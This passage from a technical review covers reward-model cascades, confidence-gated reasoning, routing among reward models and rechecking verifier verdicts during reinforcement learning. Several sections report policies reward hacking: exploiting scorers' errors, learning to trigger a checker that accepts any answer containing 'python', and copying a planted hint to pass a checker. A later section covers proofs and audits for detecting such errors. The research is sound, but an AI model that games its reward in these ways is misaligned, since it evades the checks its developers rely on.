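The table leaves out E-GRM because Xue and colleagues report neither a never-reason version nor token counts. They do compare the gate with constant reasoning on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gate raised accuracy from 75.2% to 78.4% and cut computation by 33% and latency by 35%. The paper's text gives larger reductions of 49% and 62%, but the 49% is the increase in computation when the gate is removed. MATH also measures how well the model solves problems, not how well it judges answers. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, E-GRM scored within 0.3 points of RM-R1 models of the same sizes, which always reason and also start from Qwen-Instruct models. This suggests the gate does little harm, but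 how much it reduced computation on those benchmarks is unknown.

### Why low confidence is a poor guide to savings

Low confidence marks pairs on which the quick verdict may be wrong, but these are not always the pairs that reasoning would correct. Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) measured this difference in *ThinkJev* using Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that can answer with or without reasoning, so they trained nothing. Across 8,359 multiple-choice decisions, the model was right 62.2% of the time without reasoning and 82.7% with it. The gated version, which reasoned on only some decisions, scored 81.6%. It kept 95% of the accuracy gain from reasoning but still used 81% of the reasoning tokens.

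Part of the explanation is that uncertain decisions take longer. The gate triggered reasoning on only 62% of decisions, but those were the ones with the longest reasoning. The rest of the explanation is that some of the reasoning was wasted. The model was rarely confident on chess puzzles, so it used reasoning on 98% of them, but accuracy rose only from 40.4% to 45.8%. It reasoned just as often on date comparisons, where accuracy rose from 35.5% to 99.0%. Confidence alone cannot distinguish these cases. A learned rule that predicts rescues minus harms, like the one Jitkrittum and colleagues trained, might distinguish them, but neither CAMEL nor Fast-Slow Thinking RM uses one.

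Ding and colleagues avoided some of the waste by stopping the reasoning early. At fixed points, the system closes the unfinished reasoning, reads the answer probabilities and stops if confidence is high enough. This cut token use to 72% of the original at the same accuracy. It helped much less with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, which already reasons briefly.

### One model or two

One set of weights is simpler to host than two, and a developer does not have to pay for an outside judge. The model can also reuse the prompt it has already processed when it starts to reason, but this saves little time. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the first reasoning token arrived only 59 milliseconds sooner, while a gated verdict took 19 seconds on average.

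Training is more complicated, because each mode can affect the other. In Fast-Slow Thinking RM, training the reasoning changed quick-verdict accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and training the first token beforehand improved the reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on JudgeBench with that first stage and 55.1% without it, because without it the model often failed to reach a verdict. In *StartLux-Decision*, by contrast, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning got worse after they trained models on millions of quick decisions. When asked to reason, the 4-billion version wrote little or no reasoning on about 40% of questions, and the 9-billion version ran to the length limit on about 70%. They fixed this with more fine-tuning on written reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning with a length penalty.

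Both modes rely on the same knowledge and any biases the model learned from its preference data, so reasoning may repeat the quick verdict's mistakes. The evidence is mixed. The 8-billion-parameter Fast-Slow model got 7.8% of RM-Bench pairs wrong in both modes, over three times the 2.4% expected if the errors were independent. On JudgeBench, the overlap was about as large as expected for independent errors. Confident errors are harder to fix. Fast-Slow's gate accepted 214 wrong quick verdicts, and reasoning would have corrected only 64 of them. CAMEL's gate accepted 986, of which reasoning would have corrected 403.

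Using two models does not guarantee different blind spots either, since GPT-6 repeated nearly all of the errors that Jev made with complete confidence.

The clearer drawback of a single model is that its own reasoning limits its accuracy, however well it decides when to reason. Even when they always reason, CAMEL and the 8-billion-parameter Fast-Slow model score about 72% on JudgeBench, while the cascade from Jev to GPT-6 reached 92% on 270 pairs from the same benchmark. A developer with a two-model cascade can switch to a better judge without retraining anything.

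A hybrid with a larger judge is not always more accurate. Wu and colleagues compared their Fast-Slow model with Xu and colleagues' cascade from an 8-billion-parameter reward model to DeepSeek-R1. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the worse answer, the Fast-Slow model scored 87.0% and the cascade 65.3%. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 78.9%, so the small model's reasoning was more accurate than the much larger judge's, at least on this kind of pair. The small model had been trained to judge and started from a newer base model, while DeepSeek-R1 was only prompted to judge.

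### Use as a reward

None of the three papers reports training a policy with its model as the reward. They use reinforcement learning to train the judge itself, so all the evidence above comes from fixed test sets.

In training, the gate would save computation but little waiting time. The 8-billion-parameter Fast-Slow model kept its quick verdict on only 35% of RM-Bench pairs, so almost every group of answers would have to wait for at least one reasoned verdict.

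When one group mixes the two modes, the scale of the scores also needs care. Both modes produce probabilities for the same two letters, which avoids the worst of the scale mismatch that comes with adding an outside judge's grades. However, Ding and colleagues found that reasoning raises raw confidence much more than it raises accuracy. To calibrate Qwen3.5-27B, they had to divide its log-probabilities by about 1.7 before reasoning and by 4.1 after it. A developer who used the raw margins as rewards would therefore give reasoned pairs too much influence on the update.

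Calibration on individual answers can also fail when answers are selected for high scores. Zhuang and colleagues used their 9-billion-parameter model to check answers, and those it rated 80–90% likely to be correct were correct 92% of the time. When they kept only the highest-rated of 32 answers to each question, accuracy in the same confidence range fell to 78%. Training selects for high scores at every update, so a gate that relies on high confidence would probably let through more errors than these benchmarks suggest.

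## Does routing during reinforcement learning produce a better model?

Routing during reinforcement learning probably produces a better model, but the measured gain is small and based on very few training runs. The most direct test comes from Xu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), whose cascade sends pairs with a high uncertainty score *u* to DeepSeek-R1. They compared policies trained on the cascade's rewards with policies trained without a judge and policies trained with random routing.

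### One group of answers

For each prompt, the policy writes four answers, which form six pairs. The reward model reads each pair in both orders, which gives a combined score difference *p* and an average uncertainty *u*. If *u* is above the threshold, the judge's verdict replaces *p* and counts as 2 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

Suppose the threshold is 1.30 and the reward model produces these values, where a positive difference favors the first answer named:

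| Pair | Score difference *p* | Uncertainty *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 1.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.3 | 1.22 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.2 | 1.28 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

An answer's advantage is the average of its three differences, so answer 1 would start with (0.7 + 0.4 + 1.3)/3 = 0.8. Only the pair of answers 1 and 3 exceeds the threshold. The system sends those two answers to DeepSeek-R1 with the prompt and a list of six criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and safety. The advantages then depend on the verdict:

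| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge call | 0.80 | −0.13 | 0.20 | −0.87 |
| Judge prefers answer 3 | 0 | −0.13 | 1.00 | −0.87 |
| Judge declares a tie | 0.67 | −0.13 | 0.33 | −0.87 |
| Judge prefers answer 1 | 1.33 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.87 |

If the judge prefers answer 3, the update makes answer 3 more likely instead of answer 1. A verdict changes the advantages of only the two answers in the pair, each by a third of the change in their score difference.

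The verdict can also contradict the reward model's other comparisons. Here answer 1 beats answer 2 by 0.7 and answer 3 beats answer 2 by 0.2, yet answer 3 now beats answer 1 by 2. No set of four scores could produce those differences, but the calculation still works because it only averages them.

### Recovery on the benchmarks

Before training any policy, Xu and colleagues ran the cascade on two fixed test sets. The reward model alone scored 87.3% on RewardBench, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.3%. On RM-Bench they scored 68.0% and 88.1%, a much wider gap. The table shows the cascade's accuracy at several escalation rates, with the recovery fraction in brackets.

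| Benchmark | Escalated | Most uncertain pairs | Random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% (38%) | 87.5% (4%) |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% (66%) | 88.2% (18%) |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% (86%) | 89.1% (36%) |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% (18%) | 70.0% (10%) |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% (43%) | 73.5% (27%) |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% (69%) | 77.1% (45%) |

On RewardBench, the random draws recovered a smaller percentage than they escalated, so comparing the cascade with them slightly overstates its advantage. Dividing recovery by the escalation rate avoids this problem. By that measure, the cascade's selection did 2.7 times as well as chance on RewardBench, where it escalated about a quarter of pairs, and 1.6 times as well on RM-Bench.

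This is a good gain given how weakly uncertainty predicts accuracy. On their poster, Xu and colleagues report a correlation between the two of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. Part of the gain comes from avoiding some of the judge's mistakes. On ordinary chat in RewardBench, the cascade reached 98.3% accuracy with 42.5% of all pairs escalated to the judge, while the reward model and the judge each scored below 96% alone.

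Because uncertain pairs take longer to judge, escalating the most uncertain 42.5% of RewardBench pairs took 55% as long as judging them all. Escalating uncertain pairs still scores higher than escalating random ones when both methods get the same time. In 540 seconds, the cascade could escalate the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs and score 90.6%, while random routing could escalate 42.5% in 541 seconds and score 89.1%. On RM-Bench, the cascade scored 76.6% in 2,200 seconds, compared with about 75% for random routing in the same time, estimated by interpolating between its runs.

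### What the trained policies gained

The policy and the reward model both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy trained on 19,456 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied requests, in a single pass of 76 updates. Six pairs per prompt gave 116,736 comparisons.

Xu and colleagues trained seven policies: one with the reward model alone, three with different escalation thresholds, and three with random routing. For each batch in the random runs, the system counted the pairs that exceeded the threshold and sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs. They tested the policies on three benchmarks of open-ended requests. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to one from an older GPT-4 model, and the AlpacaEval score used here corrects for length. MT-Bench grades answers from 1 to 10.

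| Reward during training | Pairs judged | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, untrained | – | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| Reward model alone | 0 | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs escalated | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs escalated | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| Uncertain pairs escalated | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Random routing | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
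| Random routing | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| Random routing | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Training on the reward model alone raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 3.6 points. Escalating 18.3% of pairs to the judge added another 1.7 points, while random routing at about the same rate added 0.4. On AlpacaEval, escalation added about one point. MT-Bench scores barely changed, and one of the random runs tied for the best score.

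GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers, so the cascade's gain did not come merely from fitting the policies to DeepSeek-R1's scoring. Longer answers do not explain the gain either, because length stayed about the same.

However, the differences are small compared with the noise. Each Arena-Hard win rate has a confidence interval of about two points on either side, which covers only the evaluation of one trained policy. Xu and colleagues report one training run per setting, so their results don't measure the variation between runs. They averaged three runs of the AlpacaEval evaluation, but that doesn't measure it either. The weakest random run gives some idea of the noise, since it scored 1.6 points below the reward model alone on Arena-Hard but tied for first on MT-Bench.

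The more persuasive evidence is that selection beat random routing at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. If selection made no difference, it would still score higher in all three pairs of runs on a given benchmark one time in eight, so a real effect is likely but not certain.

The team didn't train a policy on the judge alone, so these runs don't show how much of the judge's benefit the cascade recovered. The cascade recovered 89% (1.7 of 1.9 points) if such a policy would have scored 30% on Arena-Hard, but 29% if it would have scored 34%. Training that policy looks feasible, since the 116,736 verdicts would take just under ten hours at the hosted judge's limit of 200 requests a minute.

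The recovery fractions from the benchmarks are a poor substitute, partly because the policy's own answers seemed much more similar to the reward model's training data. A threshold of 1.30 escalated 42.5% of pairs on RewardBench and 44.1% on RM-Bench but only 9.0% during training. The policy's answers may have been easier to compare, or they may have contained errors that resembled the training data too closely for *u* to detect. Judging a random sample of the unescalated pairs would have distinguished these explanations.

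Seventy-six updates is also a short run. The longest runs by Liu, Yu and colleagues, in which policies learned to exploit their scorers, lasted 1,200 updates. In a longer run, a cascade might help more, because the reward model's mistakes have more time to affect the policy, or it might help less, if the policy learns to exploit mistakes that never trigger an escalation.

### How much should a verdict count?

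A win awarded by the judge always counts as 2, whether the winner is slightly better or the loser is nonsense. Differences between reward-model scores can be small or large, so the system is averaging numbers that carry different information.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 2 means that the preferred answer has an 88% chance of being better. More generally, a verdict that is right with probability *a* corresponds to a difference of

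$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

which is 1.4 for a judge that is right 80% of the time and 2.9 for one that is right 95% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 88.1% of RM-Bench pairs, so 2 happens to suit its average. But it was right on 95.7% of the mathematics pairs and 76.8% of the chat pairs, which correspond to differences of 3.1 and 1.2. A calibrated system would therefore give a verdict on mathematics about two and a half times as much weight as a verdict on chat.

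The judge's fixed verdicts may also outweigh the reward model's scores. On the poster, the axis for reward-model differences runs from about −2 to 2, so a win from the judge seems to count as much as the reward model's strongest preferences. If the reward model's differences averaged 0.5 in size and the judge never declared a tie, the 18.3% of pairs sent to the judge would contribute 47% of the total across all pairs.

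A correct verdict can therefore do damage even when the reward model already agreed with it. In the example, the reward model narrowly preferred answer 1 to answer 3. When the judge confirms this, answer 3's advantage falls from 0.20 to −0.33, so the update discourages an answer it would otherwise have encouraged. Random routing mostly escalates pairs on which the reward model is right, so it would cause many such changes. This could help explain why the random runs gained so little, but so could noise.

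The comparison with random routing is better controlled than the comparison with no routing. Escalation changes both which answer wins and the size of the update, but random routing produces about as many large verdicts as the cascade does. Since the runs with random routing did not clearly beat the reward model alone, the size of the verdicts probably doesn't explain the cascade's gain.

A judge could instead give graded verdicts, for example by using the probabilities it assigns to each label. *Silence the Judge* (2026) offers some indirect support for this. Its method rewards each answer in proportion to how close its internal representation is to the group's consensus. Policies trained this way did at least as well as those trained on a GPT-4o judge's right-or-wrong verdicts, which *Silence the Judge* attributes to the graded scores. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison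 doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

Adding the two scores together can reward answers that fail the automatic check. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the check gives broken code a reward of zero, but a judge can still give it partial credit. If the judge's score is 0.4 and its weight is 0.5, the broken code earns 0.2. If every answer in the group is broken, the update favors the one the judge scored highest. The suggested fix is to ignore the judge's score whenever the check fails.

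### Why a more accurate scorer can train a worse policy

Even if verdicts were converted perfectly, accuracy would not reliably predict training results. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, while the update also depends on how far apart the scores are. If one scorer gives four answers 3, 2, 1 and 0 and another gives them 1.503, 1.502, 1.501 and 1.500, the two have the same accuracy, but the advantages from the second are a thousand times smaller.

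Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem about *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores across answers that the policy is likely to write to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two such answers' scores:

$$V = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

They prove that the time *T* needed to raise the policy's average reward by a given amount satisfies

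$$T \ge C\,\bar V^{-1/3}$$

where *V̄* is the average variance over the training prompts at the start, and *C* depends on the size of the gain, the length of the answers and other features of the setup. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the score, and it holds however accurate the scorer is. The reason is that a small variance makes the gradient small. It also keeps the gradient from growing quickly, so the policy can't escape the flat region by taking a few good steps.

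The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so the team also ran experiments. They treated a strong public reward model as the true measure of quality and trained five weaker reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training answers written by the policy. They made a sixth scorer by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. On a common scale, the sixth had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and picked the better of two policy answers only 59–66% of the time.

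The team used each scorer to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters three times. The perfectly accurate scorer, whose scores were squeezed into a narrow range, raised true quality more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the data, one of the weaker reward models did better than the true scores, which had a variance of only 0.26. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative sign means little, because there were only a handful of scorers and one was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

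Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the less accurate reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could later fall as the policy exploited their errors. High variance also doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but without a matching rise in true quality.

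Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar mismatch. They trained policies to answer science questions, each with a list of weighted criteria. To score the answers cheaply, they took a frozen Qwen3 model, read its internal state after it had processed an answer and one criterion, and trained a linear classifier on that state to predict whether GPT-4o would consider the criterion met. The version of this distilled reward model used in reinforcement learning needed 500 labelled answers, and the GPT-4o labels cost about $2.43.

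| Scorer | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Distilled, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Distilled, 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Distilled, 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Judge, 8B | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Agreement is the macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to criteria met and unmet. GPT-4o graded the trained policies, and the policy scored 0.232 before training. Training with the most accurate scorer produced the worst of the five policies. Training with the 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote out a yes or no for each criterion, produced a better policy despite the judge's much lower agreement.

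After 800 updates, Xie and colleagues measured how much the rewards from three of the scorers varied within eight groups of four answers. The 8B distilled model gave every answer close to the maximum reward, with an average standard deviation within groups of 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B distilled model and 0.102 for the judge. Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B model's near-constant rewards left the policy with too little to learn from.

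That explanation is incomplete, because the team measured the rewards late in training. By then, the policy may have learned to get high scores from the 8B model without giving better answers (reward hacking), which may have made the scores constant. One of the policy's answers repeated stray formatting text, and GPT-4o gave it no reward. If the training algorithm divided by the standard deviation of the group, as GRPO usually does, it would also have scaled differences of 0.0005 up to full-sized advantages. The policy would then still have been updated, but on noise.

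The ranking is also uncertain. Each policy was trained once and tested on one set of 100 questions, and the 95% intervals for the best and worst of the trained policies just touch. The classifiers used in reinforcement learning had fewer training labels than the ones used to measure agreement, so the 8B classifier may have been less accurate in training than the table shows.

In the same study, scoring took a total of 2.3 hours with the 1.7B distilled model and 25 hours with the 8B judge, nearly 11 times as long. But the scoring calls ran in parallel and took up only part of each update, so the whole run shortened by just a fifth, from 11.2 hours to 8.9.

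A cascade should track the spread of scores within each group as well as the accuracy. A group with almost identical scores is a candidate for escalation even if *u* is low, because the reward model offers no guidance there and a judge might. The judge call is wasted if the answers are equally good. *VeriGate* (2026) applies a similar rule to problems with checkable answers. It calls a second scorer, which grades individual steps, only when every answer in a group fails the check. This also keeps all the scores in a group on the same scale.

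### Routing among reward models

Two other systems route during training, but they choose among several cheap reward models, which may be good at different things. Both train the policy with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of answers marked better and worse. DPO uses only which answer in each pair won, so mixing scorers with different scales does no harm. A cascade could use DPO for the same reason, but it would discard the reward model's graded scores.

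Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a player must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. For each batch of prompts, the system picks one of four reward models with 7 billion parameters, according to

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \Big( c^\top\theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}\Big)$$

The vector *c* summarizes the prompts in the batch. The first term predicts the payoff from reward model *k*, and the second adds a bonus if the system has rarely tried that model on similar prompts. After training on the batch, the system records the payoff, which is higher when the DPO loss is lower.

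On three reasoning tests, a Llama-3-8B policy trained this way averaged 76.3%. It averaged 74.9% when trained with the reward model that ranked highest on RewardBench, 74.7% with a reward model chosen at random for each batch, and 73.7% with the average score of all four reward models. Averaging also took twice as long, because every reward model had to score every answer.

BayesianRouter, from *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025), chooses a reward model separately for each pair of answers. It first trains a small network on about 50,000 labelled pairs to predict which of four reward models will judge a pair correctly. These predictions become the bandit's starting estimates. During training, the system draws a plausible performance score for each reward model from its current estimates and uses the model with the highest draw, so it keeps trying models whose performance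 is still uncertain.

The policy trained with BayesianRouter beat the starting policy in 63.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Training with the best single reward model gave 61.9%, a majority vote of all four 60.8%, LASeR 60.5% and random choice 58.4%. BayesianRouter also led on the other four benchmarks, beating the best single reward model on each by 0.4 to 2.5 points. The results table has no error bars. LASeR did worse than the best single model, contrary to the results in its own paper, so its advantage seems to depend on the pool of reward models and the data.

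Wu and Lu trained policies on 2,939 pairs with known answers to test whether better labels explained the gain. BayesianRouter labelled 88.2% of the pairs correctly, a version that never updated its predictions labelled 87.9% correctly, and one that started without any predictions labelled 85.7% correctly. The policies' AlpacaEval win rates followed the same order, at 57.6%, 56.7% and 55.8%. Routing added little to label accuracy, though, because the best single reward model labelled 87.7% of the pairs correctly.

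These results support the claim that choosing a scorer for each sample can improve a policy, but neither pool contains an expensive judge, so they don't test whether routing can recover a judge's quality at lower cost. Wu and Lu leave that trade-off to future work. Adding a judge to either pool would also require a different payoff, because the DPO loss is low when labels agree with what the policy has already learned, even if the labels are wrong. A judge that corrected the reward models' mistakes could raise the loss at first, and the bandit would learn to avoid the judge.

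## Should accepted or rejected answers be checked again?

A reward model can accept or overrate a bad answer, or reject or underrate a good one. Sending only accepted answers to the judge corrects the first kind of mistake, while sending only rejected answers corrects the second. Either way, the reward model's score determines which answers the judge sees, so the system doesn't need a separate uncertainty signal.

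Much of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where the cheap scorer is often a *rule checker*. This program compares a final answer with a reference answer, or runs code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

| | Recheck accepted answers | Recheck rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| An answer earns the reward if | both scorers accept it | either scorer accepts it |
| The second check can remove | false acceptances | false rejections |
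| The second check can add | false rejections | false acceptances |
| Judge calls per 100 answers, if the rule checker accepts 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Judge calls per 100 answers, if the rule checker accepts 90 | 90 | 10 |

As the policy improves, the scorer accepts more of its answers, so the judge has more work if it rechecks accepted answers and less if it rechecks rejected ones. A developer can limit the rechecking of accepted answers by sending the judge only a sample of them or, if the scorer gives graded scores, only those with the highest scores.

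### Which mistake does more harm?

If mistakes are random, the two kinds should do roughly equal harm. Suppose a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones. A wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻, so the difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

The update depends only on differences between rewards, so only *J* matters, which is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. With no other errors, accepting 20% of wrong answers reduces *J* to 0.8, as does rejecting 20% of right answers.

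*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors and found that random ones mostly slow learning. In a study of code generation, the policy scored 20.8 without errors. With *J* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

Many errors follow a pattern, and a policy can learn to trigger the ones that earn rewards. In an arithmetic experiment in the survey, researchers made a checker wrongly accept answers that contained the word "python". Policies trained with this checker were correct 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% for policies trained without the flaw. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

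False rejections don't escalate this way, because the policy gets no reward for repeating a rejected answer. They still slow early learning and lower final accuracy, and they can cause odd behavior. For example, one policy began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

### The highest scores are the most suspect

Picking the highest-scoring answers also picks out the scorer's mistakes. Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of answers so badly that they outscore every good one. If a developer draws 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping an overrated answer is

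$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47$$

The reward model overrates 1% of all answers but 47% of those chosen for having the highest score. That share is 92% when the choice is among 256 answers. Zhuang and colleagues saw a mild case of the same effect when accuracy dropped after they kept the best of 32 answers. Reinforcement learning also selects for high scores, at every update.

Selection also lets a judge find these mistakes in few calls. The judge could start with the highest-scoring answer and work down until it reaches a good one. In the example, this takes an average of 1.64 calls per set of 64 answers, because the average set contains 0.64 overrated answers and the judge needs one more call to confirm the winner. Checking the same number of random answers would find any given overrated answer less than 3% of the time. The system could then assign the lowest score in the group to each answer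 that fails the check, which keeps all the scores on the reward model's scale.

### Accuracy among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated how much errors matter at each score level. They start from a known result about training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The policy that best balances reward and penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

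where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the scores of the starting policy's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let *t*(*u*) be the true quality percentile of an answer with score *u*. The trained policy then beats the starting policy with probability

$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The weight *e*^(*u*/β) rises steeply with the score. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of the scores accounts for 63% of the trained policy's answers, and the bottom half accounts for less than 1%. For four different scorers, the formula gives these win rates:

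| Scorer | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 (weaker penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 90% | 99% |
| Ranks the worst half in reverse order | 90% | 99% |
| Ranks the best half in reverse order | 60% | 51% |
| Puts the worst 1% above all the others | 81% | 37% |

The policy moves equally far from its starting point in every row of a column, so the differences within a column come only from the ranking. Mistakes among low-scoring answers have almost no effect. The last row is an extreme version of the earlier example, in which the scorer overrates 1% of answers. With the stronger penalty, the policy still improves a good deal, but with the weaker one it ends up worse than where it started. Zhang and colleagues also found that a scorer that ranks only the best 10% correctly performs almost as well as a perfect one once the policy has moved a moderate distance.

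The formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, so the team also ran experiments. GPT-4.1 wrote a *rubric*, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, for each prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini scored answers against it. GPT-4.1 then refined the rubrics by looking for differences between two answers to the same prompt. The answers came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or a varied set of strong models. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics and measured how often the trained model beat Qwen3-8B.

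| Pairs used to refine the rubrics | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weak answers | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
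| Four great, varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

An accuracy below 50% is not worse than guessing here, because the team counted ties as errors.

The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. Refining with the good pair made the rubrics more accurate on weak answers, while the great pair made them more accurate on strong answers and produced a better policy in all three domains. The varied pairs in the last two rows fit the theory less well, since they gave slightly lower accuracy on strong answers but better policies. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, which may have inflated the win rates. But scores on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, also rose, from 0.300 with the unrefined rubrics to 0.351 with the last set.

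These experiments improved the scorer but did not test a judge that rechecks its verdicts. They still suggest that a limited number of judge calls would be most useful on the highest-scoring answers.

### Why the training record can't expose false acceptances

It would be cheaper to detect false acceptances from the training run itself, without any judge. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method can do this reliably from the checker's verdicts alone. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training against rule checkers.)

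The proof compares two imaginary training runs with the same checker, starting policy and random numbers. Every answer the checker accepts is right in the first run, but some are wrong in the second. The policy writes the same first batch of answers in both runs and the checker gives them the same rewards, so the updates are identical, and so is the next batch. This repeats at every step, so the two runs produce the same record of answers, rewards and weights. Any alarm based on that record must therefore go off in both runs or in neither. If it goes off, it is a false alarm in the first run, and if it doesn't, it misses the errors in the second.

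For the same reason, no method that relies on the record can be guaranteed to fix the problem. If the right and wrong answers among those accepted were swapped, the record would stay the same, so a method that had suppressed the wrong answers would now suppress the right ones.

The proof shows that a guarantee requires information from outside the training record. A developer's knowledge of the task is one source of such information. For example, knowing that a single bracket can't be a correct answer rules out some of the possibilities.

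Accepted errors can also become more common on their own during training, since the checker gives them the same reward as right answers. Moya and colleagues give a simple case with one right answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer. Whichever of the two accepted answers starts out more common gains on the other, because the policy writes it more often and training therefore reinforces it more often.

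### Correcting training with audits

An *audit* is a check of a scored answer by a more trusted source. In Moya and colleagues' method, an auditor checks a random share of the accepted answers for errors. The system uses the errors found to estimate *h*, the direction in weight space that would make accepted errors more likely. It counts each of these errors several times to account for errors in the accepted answers that weren't audited. It then subtracts a multiple of *h* from the usual update.

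Subtracting *h* can also make right answers less likely, because the policy uses the same weights to write both. To prevent this, the projected version of the method first removes the part of *h* that points along *g*, the direction that raises the acceptance rate:

$$v = h - \frac{g^\top h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

For a small enough step, subtracting *v* leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, so if accepted wrong answers become less common, right answers must become more common. This assumes that the checker never rejects a right answer.

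The team tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, using a table in the prompt. The checker checked only the last pair of the 12-digit result. Each prompt also included a hint with the right last pair but a wrong beginning, so the policy could earn the reward by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the policy on a mix of right answers, copied hints and answers the checker would reject. Each run then used 320 answers, and the results are averages of five runs.

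| Training | Audits per run | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Checker alone | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| All accepted answers audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| A quarter of accepted answers audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

With the checker alone, the policy learned to copy the hint almost every time. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers kept 97% of the gain in correctness from auditing them all. Auditing them all saved little compared with judging all 320 answers, because the checker accepted most of them. The projection made less difference than the theory suggests. Subtracting *h* itself gave slightly higher final correctness than the projected version, at 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter. But the projected version improved faster, reaching 85% correctness after five rounds, compared with 66% when subtracting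 *h* itself.

The effect is large, but the setting was very favorable. The audits used true labels, whereas a judge can be wrong. If a judge accepted the same errors as the checker, the correction would not remove them, and by the same proof the judge's verdicts would not reveal the problem. The task was also tiny, and one trick worked on every prompt, so a few audits were enough to teach the policy to avoid it. A policy that used many rare tricks would probably need far more audits.

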